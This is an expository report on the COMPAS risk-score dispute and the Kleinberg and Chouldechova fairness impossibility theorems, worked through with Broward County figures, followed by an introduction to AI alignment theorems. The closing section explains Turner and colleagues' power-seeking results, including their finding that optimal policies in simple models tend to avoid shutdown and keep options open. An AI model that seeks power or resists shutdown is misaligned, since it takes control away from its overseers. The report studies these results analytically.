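# What the reception of the fairness impossibility theorems teaches about reading AI alignment theorems

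## The COMPAS dispute and the theorems being compared

The fairness theorems are two results from 2016 about risk scores, which estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as commit another crime. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved one in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, and Chouldechova (2017) concurrently proved the other in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Both show that when groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs, no score can meet several common standards of fairness at once, except in rare cases. Some readers took this as proof that fairness is impossible, others objected, and later work narrowed the claim.

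A more recent set of theorems concerns AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Like the fairness theorems, they rest on assumptions that are easy to lose in a summary, so the fairness case is a useful precedent.

### ProPublica's analysis of Broward County

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that many American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, is now called Equivant (Green 2022, *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*). The scores are based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Race is not one of the questions. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County, Florida, uses the scores mainly to decide whether to release a defendant before trial.

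On 23 May 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which argued that COMPAS was biased against black people. The article began with two arrests. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and black, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, worth $80 in total, with a friend. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS rated Borden high risk and Prater low risk. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for another theft.

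The article's argument depended on its data, because two cases cannot establish a pattern. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained records for all 18,610 people whom the county scored in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to later criminal records. They counted a person as reoffending if that person was arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some municipal offences. To compare mistakes, they used the 7,214 people with a full two years of follow-up and grouped medium and high scores together as "higher risk".

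The comparison used a confusion table, which sorts people by what the tool predicted and by what then happened. Here is one for an invented group of 100 defendants:

| | Low-risk rating | Higher-risk rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| New arrest | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Forty of the 100 people had a new arrest, so the *base rate* is 40 per cent. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of people with no new arrest who had a higher-risk rating, which is 20 of 60, or 33 per cent. The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of people with a new arrest who had a low-risk rating, which is 10 of 40, or 25 per cent. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of people with a higher-risk rating who had a new arrest, which is 30 of 50, or 60 per cent.

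The 20 people who were rated higher-risk but were not arrested again make up 33 per cent of everyone with no new arrest and 40 per cent of everyone rated higher-risk. Much of the COMPAS dispute is about which of these totals to divide by.

These are the Broward County counts that ProPublica published, with the rates that follow from them:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low-risk rating | 990 | 1,139 |
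| No new arrest, higher-risk rating | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low-risk rating | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher-risk rating | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called COMPAS biased because its two error rates differed by race. Among defendants who were not arrested again, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher-risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have been rated low-risk.

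### Northpointe's defence, and why both sides had true figures

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique. Its main complaint, according to the company's summary, *Response to ProPublica*, was that ProPublica chose statistics that ignored the different base rates. By the statistics Northpointe considered correct, the scores were equally accurate for both races. Its standard was equal PPV, meaning that a higher-risk rating should carry the same chance of reoffending regardless of the defendant's race. Chouldechova calls this *predictive parity*, and equality of the FPR and of the FNR across groups *error-rate balance*.

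Academic researchers defended the tool on similar grounds. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalysed ProPublica's data and found that white and black defendants in the same risk category had similar rates of new arrest. The rates were 29 per cent for white and 35 per cent for black defendants at low risk, 53 and 56 per cent at medium risk, and 73 and 75 per cent at high risk. They also objected that ProPublica had tested the scale on pretrial defendants, although its developers had built it for people on probation or parole. That is a fair point about the tool's design but a weaker one against ProPublica, because Broward County was using the scale on pretrial defendants.

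Both sides' main figures were correct. ProPublica divided the 805 black defendants who had a higher-risk rating and no new arrest by all 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest. The result was 45 per cent, far higher than the 23 per cent for white defendants. Northpointe's standard requires dividing the same 805 by all 2,174 black defendants with a higher-risk rating, which gives 37 per cent, slightly lower than the 41 per cent for white defendants.

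The two calculations measure different things. A judge wants to know how likely a defendant with a given score is to reoffend, and whether that depends on the defendant's race. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely he is to get a high-risk score anyway. A tool that treats the races alike on the judge's question may still treat them differently on the defendant's.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, explained how the gap arises. In their version of the data, 60 per cent of white and 61 per cent of black defendants with a score of seven reoffended, so the score meant the same for both groups. But black defendants reoffended at a higher rate overall, so more of them were rated medium or high risk (58 per cent, against 33 per cent of white defendants). Because the proportion of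 mistakes within each category was the same for both groups, a larger share of the black defendants who did not reoffend were also rated medium or high risk.

ProPublica published two replies that summer, both listed in its *July 2016 Archive* (2016). It wrote that the company's explanation about base rates was "true, but not the whole story". Judges were using the scores to decide who went home and who stayed in jail, and the errors harmed people who had done nothing further wrong. ProPublica also pointed to a regression in which black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score after adjustment for criminal history, age, gender and later reoffending. Northpointe called that model misspecified. The regression is suggestive at best, because it left out factors such as education and employment, which the score also draws on.

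The replies contain some mistakes that matter for the later history. ProPublica wrote that 45 per cent of black higher-risk defendants "were misclassified". The figure in its own table is 37 per cent; 45 per cent is the share of black defendants with no new arrest who were rated higher-risk. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica also claimed that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. Its table shows the opposite, with rates of 59 per cent for white defendants and 63 per cent for black defendants. These mistakes don't affect the disparity in error rates. But the reporters who made them had built the tables, and someone reading the numbers in a news story was much less likely to keep the denominators apart.

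Northpointe also objected to grouping medium scores with high ones, which it thought inflated the FPR. This objection is weak, because ProPublica found a larger disparity when it counted only the high scores, and Chouldechova, working from the same data, found unequal error rates at every cut-off she examined. She also found that the tool satisfied predictive parity at any cut-off of 4 or more, so her analysis supports the main factual claim of each side.

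Two doubts about the data remain. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its two-year files, so it is safer to read the table above as the figures used in the dispute than as a settled measurement of the county. All sides also measured arrests, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues pointed out that heavier policing of black neighbourhoods may produce more arrests for the same conduct, in which case part of the difference in base rates reflects policing rather than defendants' conduct.

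### What an impossibility theorem is

By the summer of 2016, the obvious question was whether a better tool could satisfy both sides. The fairness theorems showed that no tool could, except in a couple of special cases, so they are impossibility theorems. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, call an impossibility theorem a demonstration that a problem cannot be solved as described. Such a theorem has a list of conditions, a proof that nothing meets all of them together, and usually exceptions in which the conflict disappears.

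As a toy example, suppose someone wants to share seven identical coins between two children so that each child gets the same amount, no coin is left over, and every coin stays whole. This is impossible because seven is odd, though it would be possible with an even number of coins. The proof is correct, but it would be strange to conclude from it that the children can't be treated fairly. It may be acceptable to put one coin back in the jar, or to give one child four coins and the other three. Or a nearby shop may change a coin for smaller ones, in which case the problem as stated included a restriction that the real situation didn't have.

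How much a real impossibility theorem matters in practice depends on the same considerations, including whether people want every condition on the list. Chouldechova mentions another standard, *statistical parity*, under which equal shares of each group receive a high-risk rating, but she sets it aside as hard to justify for predicting crime. A proof that courts could not have statistical parity would have troubled few people in the COMPAS dispute. But predictive parity and error-rate balance each had committed defenders who could say what went wrong without it.

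It also matters how strictly the conditions must hold. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found that a large set of models can satisfy the fairness conditions together if the conditions are relaxed slightly. Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that the conflict persists in an approximate form, so much depends on how large a difference counts as slight.

Another question is how well the theorem's setting fits the world. Green complains that the fairness literature examines one decision in isolation from the social conditions before it and the consequences after it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggested that courts might replace money bail with something like electronic monitoring, so that nobody is jailed unnecessarily. The error rates would remain unequal, as the theorems require, but a false positive would harm a defendant much less. *Algorithmic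 Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) makes the related point that the decision-maker controls only the predictions, and the theorems confirm that predictions alone cannot repair an unequal world, which is a much weaker claim than that fairness is impossible.

### AI alignment and its theorems

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what the people who build, use or live alongside them want. One difficulty is technical. Developers shape a modern system's behaviour mostly by training it on examples and feedback rather than by writing down its goals, and a system can do well in training without having learned what its developers intended. Another difficulty is deciding whose wishes count, because people want different things. Researchers have tried to prove general results about both.

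This report groups the alignment theorems into three families. The power-seeking theorems, which began with work by Alexander Turner and co-authors, concern simplified agents that try to collect as much reward as possible. Under stated conditions, such an agent would do better on most goals by keeping its options open. The aggregation theorems concern rules for combining many people's preferences into one. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) cites a result that no such rule can satisfy a set of natural fairness and independence conditions under realistic constraints on learning. Zero-error limits concern guarantees of perfectly safe behaviour. *The Alignment Trap* (2025), for example, presents separate barriers to finding, checking and learning a perfectly aligned system.

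The alignment theorems resemble the fairness theorems to different degrees. The aggregation theorems have the same form, showing that a list of attractive conditions cannot all hold. Zero-error limits are also impossibility results, but they rule out a guarantee rather than a combination of standards. The power-seeking theorems describe what is true of most goals rather than ruling anything out, and their force depends heavily on what counts as a goal and how likely each goal is to arise.

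Few authors have compared the two receptions. Work on the fairness theorems comes mainly from statistics, computer science, law and criminology, where researchers can argue about real defendants and public records. Work on the alignment theorems is largely in a separate literature on AI safety. The comparison is therefore mostly inferred from two separate bodies of work, and evidence about how people misread a theorem on risk scores does not by itself show that anyone has misread a theorem on power-seeking.

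## What Kleinberg and Chouldechova proved

The two fairness theorems reach similar conclusions about different kinds of prediction. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's theorem is about scores, such as a 40 per cent chance of a new arrest, while Chouldechova's is about the yes/no ratings a court gets by choosing a cutoff and treating everyone above it as high-risk. Both proofs need only school algebra, and following them shows exactly where the base rates come in.

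### Three conditions on a score

Kleinberg and colleagues consider a tool that uses facts about each person, such as age and past arrests, to give the person a score. The score is meant to be the probability that the person has a certain property. People who have the property are *positives*, and everyone else is a *negative*. In Broward County, the positives were the defendants who were arrested again within two years.

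With two groups of people, a fair score would have to meet three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: in each group, 40 per cent of the people with a score of 40 per cent are positives, and likewise for every other score.
- *Balance for the positive class*: positives have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the negative class*: negatives have the same average score in both groups.

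If a score isn't calibrated within groups, the same number stands for different risks for a black and a white defendant, which gives a judge a reason to treat them differently. If balance for the negative class fails, people who won't reoffend get higher scores in one group than in the other. If balance for the positive class fails, one group's reoffenders get lower scores than the other's. The two balance conditions extend the idea of equal error rates from ratings to scores. As Kleinberg and colleagues describe the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica complained that the tool lacked balance, and the tool's defenders answered that it was calibrated.

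Here is an invented score for two groups of 100 people each:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% | 20% |
| People with the group's higher score | 40 people at 90% (36 positives) | 20 people at 60% (12 positives) |
| People with the group's lower score | 60 people at 40% (24 positives) | 80 people at 10% (8 positives) |
| Average score of positives | 70% | 40% |
| Average score of negatives | 45% | 15% |

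The score is calibrated in both groups, since 36 of 40 is 90 per cent, 24 of 60 is 40 per cent, and so on. But it is badly out of balance, because group A's negatives have an average score of 45 per cent, which is higher than the average for group B's positives.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no score, however well designed, meets all three conditions except in two cases. One is *perfect prediction*, where the known facts settle the outcome for everybody, so every positive can have a score of 100 per cent and every negative a score of zero. The other is *equal base rates*. If both groups have a base rate of 45 per cent, the tool can give everyone a score of 45 per cent, which is calibrated and balanced but useless for telling people apart.

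### The proof

Let *p* be the base rate in a group, *x* the average score of its positives and *y* the average score of its negatives. Suppose a score meets all three conditions. The two balance conditions then make *x* and *y* the same in both groups.

Calibration requires that exactly 24 of the 60 people in group A with a score of 40 per cent be positives, and the scores of those 60 people also add up to 24. The sum of the scores equals the number of positives at every other score too. So the scores in a whole group add up to the number of positives in it, and the group's average score is *p*.

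There is another way to calculate the same average. A share *p* of the group averages *x* and the remaining share, 1 − *p*, averages *y*, so the average is *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

*p*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)*y*.

The left side is the amount by which the positives fall short of a full score, and the right side is the amount the negatives receive instead. In group A these are 0.6 × 0.3 and 0.4 × 0.45, which both equal 0.18. In group B they are 0.2 × 0.6 and 0.8 × 0.15, which both equal 0.12.

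There are only two cases. If *x* is less than 1, we can divide the equation through to get *p*/(1 − *p*) = *y*/(1 − *x*). The right side is the same for both groups, so the left side is too, and the groups have the same base rate. If *x* equals 1, the equation becomes (1 − *p*)*y* = 0, so *y* is zero if the group has any negatives. Every positive then scores 1 and every negative scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

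The proof does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies to a judge's private estimates as much as to software. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the tool already has the true share of positives among people with each combination of known facts, so collecting more records of the same kind would not help. New facts that predict the outcome better might shrink the conflict. The result holds even if the tool can use group membership and assign scores partly at random.

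Kleinberg and his coauthors illustrate the result with a test that estimates a person's chance of carrying a disease that more women than men carry. Unless the test is perfect, at least one of three things must be true: its estimates are skewed for at least one sex, non-carriers of one sex get higher estimates on average than non-carriers of the other, or carriers of one sex get higher estimates on average than carriers of the other. They present this as a fact about risk estimates, "not a fact about medicine," that arises when base rates differ.

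The theorem also applies only when all three conditions are required together. Suppose a tool gives everyone in groups A and B a score of 40 per cent. The average score for positives is then the same in both groups, as is the average score for negatives, so both balance conditions hold. Calibration fails, because people with that score have a 60 per cent chance of being positive in group A and a 20 per cent chance in group B.

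Equal base rates make it possible to meet all the conditions at once, but a tool can still fail them. Suppose two groups both have a base rate of 50 per cent. The tool has good information about one group and scores half its members at 90 per cent and half at 10 per cent. It has no useful information about the other group, so it gives everyone in it 50 per cent. If the scores are calibrated, positives average 82 per cent in the first group and 50 per cent in the second. The theorem does not make this disparity unavoidable, and better information about the second group could remove it. Even with equal base rates, it can be hard to find a score that meets the conditions and still distinguishes between people. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that, if the tool must give the same score to everyone with the same known facts, deciding whether such a score exists is NP-complete, which means that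 nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

### When the conditions nearly hold

In the approximate version of their theorem, Kleinberg and colleagues let each equality be off by a small proportion ε (epsilon), so that with ε = 0.01 the average scores of positives may differ between groups by up to 1 per cent of their value. If a score meets all three conditions to within ε, then the data must come close to one of the two exceptions. Either the base rates differ by no more than *f*(ε), or the positives in both groups average at least 1 − *f*(ε), where

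*f*(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

As ε shrinks to zero, *f*(ε) does too, but much more slowly because of the square root. For a tolerance of 1 per cent, *f*(ε) is about 0.105, so a score can meet the conditions that closely only if the base rates are within 10.5 percentage points of each other or the average score among positives is at least 89.5 per cent.

This bound applies to Broward County because the base rates there were 12 points apart. COMPAS's predictions were also far from perfect. Its two ratings can be turned into a calibrated score by replacing each rating with the share of people in that group and category who had a new arrest. On ProPublica's counts, the average score among defendants who had a new arrest would then be 55 per cent for black defendants and 45 per cent for white defendants. No tool of roughly that accuracy could satisfy the three conditions to within 1 per cent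 in Broward County.

For a tolerance of 5 per cent, however, *f*(ε) is about 0.32, and a 12-point gap is well within that. The bound therefore doesn't rule out a score that meets the conditions to within 5 per cent, though such a score may not exist. The approximate theorem is strong for tight tolerances but quickly weakens as they loosen, and later researchers looked for usable models at the looser tolerances.

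### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova started from the confusion table, the four counts that ProPublica had published. Her result follows from a relation between the base rate and three rates calculated from those counts.

In a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, *pN* people have a new arrest. The tool misses a share of them equal to the FNR and flags the rest, so there are (1 − FNR) × *pN* true positives. The other (1 − *p*)*N* people have no new arrest. The tool wrongly flags a share of them equal to the FPR, so there are FPR × (1 − *p*)*N* false positives.

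With a PPV of 60 per cent, there are 40 false positives for every 60 true ones, and in general the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Writing the same ratio with the two counts above gives

FPR × (1 − *p*) / ((1 − FNR) × *p*) = (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool has the same PPV and FNR in two groups. The last two factors are then equal, so the FPRs can differ only if the odds of the outcome, *p*/(1 − *p*), differ. If the base rates differ, so do the odds and therefore the FPRs, which means predictive parity and error-rate balance cannot both hold.

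This result has an exception that Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem lacks. A tool could flag only people who are certain to reoffend and still miss 70 per cent of reoffenders in each group. Its PPV would be 100 per cent, its FPR zero and its FNR 70 per cent in both groups, whatever the base rates. It would meet both of Chouldechova's standards while being far from perfect at prediction. The first version of Chouldechova's paper, from October 2016, rules out this case by requiring the PPV to lie strictly between 0 and 1. The exception matters little for crime, because hardly anyone is certain to reoffend.

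*The impossibility of “fairness”* (Miconi, 2017) gave a short general proof that adds another measure, the number of people a tool flags divided by the number who turn out to have the outcome. Miconi found that COMPAS was unequal by this measure too. It flagged 58.8 per cent of black defendants, more than the 51.4 per cent who reoffended, and 34.8 per cent of white defendants, fewer than the 39.3 per cent who reoffended.

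### Scores and cutoffs

The theorems are similar enough that people can easily run them together as "a calibrated score can't have equal error rates". That claim is false, and the invented score for groups A and B is a counterexample. Suppose a court treats everyone with a score above 50 per cent as high-risk. The resulting ratings are as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% | 20% |
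| FPR | 4 of 40, or 10% | 8 of 80, or 10% |
| FNR | 24 of 60, or 40% | 8 of 20, or 40% |
| PPV | 36 of 40, or 90% | 12 of 20, or 60% |

The score is calibrated within groups and the ratings have error-rate balance, although one base rate is three times the other. This is consistent with both theorems. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem requires some imbalance in the average scores, and here the imbalance is large. Chouldechova's requires the PPVs to differ when the error rates match, and they do differ. The false claim combines calibration, from the theorem about scores, with equal error rates, from the theorem about ratings, but nobody proved that those two conflict.

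Calibrated scores can violate predictive parity once a cutoff turns them into ratings. Everyone above the cutoff gets the same rating, but the people above it in one group may have higher scores on average than those in the other. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, point out that a single cutoff generally breaks predictive parity even when the scores are the true probabilities. They work out how to restore it with rules that depend on group membership and sometimes on chance, so two people with the same score may get different ratings.

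In the October 2016 version of her paper, Chouldechova herself mistakenly treated it as easy to verify that a well-calibrated score has equal PPVs after a cutoff. She corrected this in the February 2017 revision, where she defined predictive parity separately and warned that a well-calibrated score can lack it. The identity was right in both versions, and the mistake made little difference to her argument about COMPAS, whose PPVs were close.

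The theorems overlap. Kleinberg and colleagues note that their result also covers yes/no ratings, because a rating is a score with only two values. Calibration then requires both the PPV and the share of low-rated people who turn out to be positives to match between groups. Chouldechova's proof needs only the PPV to match. The cautious tool that misses 70 per cent of reoffenders is therefore an exception to her theorem but not to theirs, because the people it rates as low-risk would reoffend at different rates in the two groups.

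### The Broward numbers

Chouldechova's identity can be checked against ProPublica's counts. Among black defendants, for example, 1,901 had a new arrest and 1,795 did not, so the odds are 1,901/1,795, or 1.06. The tool flagged 1,369 of the 1,901, which is 72 per cent, and there were 805 false positives against those 1,369 true ones, a ratio of 0.59. The same calculation for both groups gives:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
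|---|---|---|
| Odds of a new arrest, *p*/(1 − *p*) | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| False positives per true positive, (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Share of reoffenders flagged, 1 − FNR | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Product, the FPR | 0.45 | 0.23 |

The FPR for black defendants was 1.9 times the FPR for white defendants, and the table shows where that ratio comes from. The odds of a new arrest were 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The share of reoffenders whom the tool flagged was also about 1.4 times as high for black defendants. Their slightly higher PPV reduced the ratio. So the difference in base rates accounts for much, but not all, of the disparity.

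To isolate the effect of the base rates, suppose the tool had a PPV of 60 per cent and an FNR of 35 per cent for every group, close to its overall figures of 61 and 37 per cent. Of 1,000 black defendants with a base rate of 51 per cent, 510 reoffend and the tool flags 65 per cent of them, or about 332. If those 332 are 60 per cent of everyone flagged, there must also be about 221 false positives. The other 490 defendants do not reoffend, so the FPR is 221 out of 490, or 45 per cent.

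Of 1,000 white defendants with a base rate of 39 per cent, 390 reoffend and the tool flags about 254 of them. A PPV of 60 per cent then requires about 169 false positives among the 610 who do not reoffend, which gives an FPR of 28 per cent. The group with more reoffenders has more true positives, so it must also have more false positives to keep the same PPV. Because it has fewer non-reoffenders as well, its FPR is higher.

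The resulting gap is 17 points, compared with 21 in the published figures. ProPublica's finding would have survived in a tool that satisfied Northpointe's standard exactly and also missed equal shares of both groups' reoffenders. But the published gap was somewhat larger than this, and the fairness theorems don't excuse the remainder. (Other choices for the shared PPV and FNR would give a different gap, so the 17 points are an illustration and not a measurement of the unavoidable part.)

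Barenstein's correction to the data changes the base rates but not this conclusion. He found that ProPublica's two-year file kept 998 reoffenders whom the county had screened too late for a full two years of follow-up, but dropped the non-reoffenders from the same period. Removing those reoffenders lowers the base rates from 51 to 43 per cent for black defendants and from 39 to 30 per cent for white defendants, and the PPVs fall to 55 and 49 per cent. The FPRs stay the same, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the FNRs barely move. In the corrected data, the odds of a new arrest are about 1.7 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, so the conflict between the standards is, if anything, slightly sharper.

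### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem settles which condition to give up. Chouldechova lists three ways to adjust a tool when base rates differ, each of which keeps two of the rates equal across groups and lets the other one vary. The table below applies them to Broward County. It holds the white defendants' rates at their published values and uses the identity to find what the black defendants' rates would have to be:

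| Rates kept equal | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants, as published | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| Black defendants, as published | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| Black defendants, with equal PPV and FPR | 23% | 68% | 59% |
| Black defendants, with equal PPV and FNR | 38% | 48% | 59% |
| Black defendants, with equal FPR and FNR | 23% | 48% | 70% |

With equal PPVs and FPRs, the tool would miss about two-thirds of black reoffenders, which Chouldechova considers a substantial loss of accuracy. With equal error rates, 70 per cent of black defendants rated higher-risk would reoffend, compared with 59 per cent of white defendants given that rating. She suggests that equal error rates may be the best option in some cases, and that a court could achieve them by using different cutoffs for different groups. The identity shows only that each row is arithmetically consistent. A real tool could reach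 those rates only if it predicted well enough.

Her preference rests on a further argument about harm. She considers a policy in which high-risk defendants get the maximum penalty and low-risk defendants get the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is then the difference in FPR multiplied by the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the maximum were twelve months and the minimum zero, black non-reoffenders would get about two and a half months more on average than white non-reoffenders at the Broward rates. This conclusion depends on what a high-risk rating leads to. Chouldechova notes that some agencies use scores to decide who gets help in avoiding further crime, and there a high rating may be a benefit.

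Kleinberg and colleagues are more neutral. They say they don't aim to recommend how to handle the conflict or to establish which standards a particular tool violates. They suggest that where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, people might keep calibration and only the balance condition that matters more. They leave open the question of when a score can satisfy both.

The theorems alone also don't determine how large the conflict is in a given case, which depends on the base rates and the tool's accuracy. With base rates of 51 and 49 per cent, a PPV of 60 per cent and an FNR of 35 per cent, the FPRs would be 45 and 42 per cent. The standards are still incompatible, but few people would sue over a difference of three percentage points. Miconi observes that the discrepancies between the measures tend to shrink as a tool's errors shrink, so better prediction helps even when perfect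 prediction is out of reach.

The proofs take the base rate *p* as given and do not address why it differs between groups. Kleinberg and colleagues make no assumption about the process that produced the data, so a gap caused by heavier policing has the same effect in the algebra as a gap caused by a difference in conduct. Chouldechova names her reliance on recorded rather than actual reoffending as a key limitation of her analysis.

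The theorems also don't determine whether courts should use such tools. Judges' estimates face the same conflict, so anyone who cites the theorems as grounds for scrapping COMPAS would have to explain why judges are better. Chouldechova ends by defending data-driven tools, citing research in which they tend to be more accurate than professional judgement. She writes that "we should not abandon the data-driven approach on the basis of negative headlines" and that the task is to make sure the tools are free of biases that could cause disparate harm where they are used. She also insists that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, so a tool can pass a statistical test and still treat people unfairly.

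Kleinberg and colleagues' broadest conclusion is that, outside the exceptions, any set of risk scores is open to some natural criticism on grounds of bias. Such criticisms can still have merit. Chouldechova found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge. Some of the remaining gap may again be the effect of different base rates among otherwise similar defendants, and some may be a defect that a better tool would not have. Miconi warns that although every imperfect tool will look biased by some measure when base rates differ, this does not make any particular bias a mathematical artefact.

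## What the alignment theorems prove

Of the three families of alignment theorems, the aggregation theorems are closest in form to the fairness theorems, and the power-seeking theorems are furthest from them.

### States, rewards and optimal policies

The power-seeking theorems concern Markov decision processes, which are simple models of an agent acting in an environment. The environment is a finite set of *states*. At each step the agent takes an action, and that action, sometimes together with chance, determines the next state. A reward function gives every state a number. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an *optimal policy* collects at least as much reward as any other policy.

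How much reward a policy collects depends on a *discount rate* γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.5, a reward three steps away counts for an eighth of its value. When γ is 0, only the next step's reward counts. When γ is 1, the theorems use the average reward over an endless future, so a reward collected only once makes no difference.

In an invented example, a robot stands at a fork. The left hallway leads only to a switch that turns the robot off for good. The right hallway leads to three rooms, A, B and C, and the robot stays forever in whichever room it enters. The off state and the three rooms are *end states* because the robot never leaves them. If the off state has a reward of 5 and the rooms have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the policy with the highest average reward in the long run goes left and switches the robot off. The model contains no survival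 instinct, so the robot avoids the switch only when a room has a higher reward.

### Power as average achievable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. It treats each reward function as a goal, so the power of a state is roughly the best result the agent could get from there, averaged over many reward functions. In symbols,

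POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from state *s* onwards, and E is the average over reward functions *R* drawn from some distribution. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent cannot control the state it is already in. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the off state, the robot receives the same reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2. From the right hallway, the robot can choose the best of three rooms, and the highest of their three rewards averages 3/4. The right hallway therefore has more power than the off state or the left hallway, which leads nowhere else. Going right counts as *power-seeking* because it leads to a state with more power.

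This definition is much broader than the everyday one, since even having three rooms to choose from counts. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand whether agents that seek power in this sense tend to disempower others.

### What "most" means

The power of a state depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the distribution contains only one function, which gives 1 to the off state and 0 to everything else, the off state has the most power possible. Turner and colleagues wanted to describe what usually happens without having to pick a distribution.

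They got one by shuffling rewards. Take any reward function and hand out its numbers among the states in every possible way. The resulting set of reward functions is the *orbit* of the original. They do the same with distributions, where shuffling changes which state gets which random reward. If *f* and *g* are two quantities that depend on the distribution *D*, then

*f*(*D*) ≥<sub>most</sub> *g*(*D*)

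means that in every orbit, the members with *f* greater than *g* are at least as numerous as the members with *f* less than *g*. Ties count for neither side.

So "most" refers to a count that gives every rearrangement the same weight, not to the probability that a real system will have a particular goal. Turner and colleagues point this out in a footnote, and they concede in their discussion that "AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function".

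### The two main theorems

The paper's theorem about keeping options open compares two actions, *a* and *b*, in the same state *s*. Suppose that everything the agent could do after *b* has a copy among the things it could do after *a*. A copy is the same pattern of visits with the states relabelled. Then, under side conditions that keep the routes from overlapping,

average POWER after *a* ≥<sub>most</sub> average POWER after *b*, and

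P(*a* is optimal in *s*) ≥<sub>most</sub> P(*b* is optimal in *s*),

at every discount rate. The robot's left route, a hallway and then the off state forever, has a copy on the right, a hallway and then room A forever. The right hallway also leads to rooms B and C, so going right tends to be both power-seeking and optimal.

The proof starts with any reward function that makes left strictly better than right. It swaps the rewards of the two hallways, and swaps the rewards of the off state and room A. The route to room A is then worth what the left route was worth, and vice versa, so right is now better than left. Every reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner in the same orbit that favours right, so those that favour left can't be in the majority.

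This argument needs a very exact symmetry. If the off switch were at the fork itself, with no hallway, the left route would have no copy on the right, because it would be one step shorter. The paper's theorem about end states gets around this by considering only the long-run average reward, which hallways do not affect. Let *L* and *M* be two sets of long-run outcomes that the agent can reach from *s*. If *L* contains a copy of *M*, and neither set shares any states with the remaining outcomes that could be best, then

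P(some outcome in *L* is best) ≥<sub>most</sub> P(some outcome in *M* is best).

In the example, *L* is the three rooms and *M* is the off state. More generally, when an agent can reach several end states, policies with the best long-run average reward tend not to finish in any particular one of them. Because models often represent shutdown as a single end state, Turner and colleagues conclude that such policies tend to avoid shutdown. In their Pac-Man example, dying leads straight to one "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. Most ways of rewarding the game's states therefore favour staying alive, even though most are nothing like the game's real scoring.

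There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the robot's four end states. The off state gets the 4 in six of them and a room gets it in the other 18, so the best end state is not shutdown in three cases out of four. Shuffling the rewards of the fork and the hallways as well doesn't change this proportion. It is also the same if the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, since each end state is then equally likely to have the highest. With 99 rooms instead of three, the proportion would be 99 per cent.

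The three-in-four share comes from counting the cases in this example. The theorem guarantees only that at least as many cases favour a room as favour the off state. Turner and colleagues leave open whether more copies of the smaller set make the tendency stronger in general. The share also depends on the discount rate. At γ = 0, the robot's choice depends only on which hallway has the higher reward, and random rewards favour left and right equally often.

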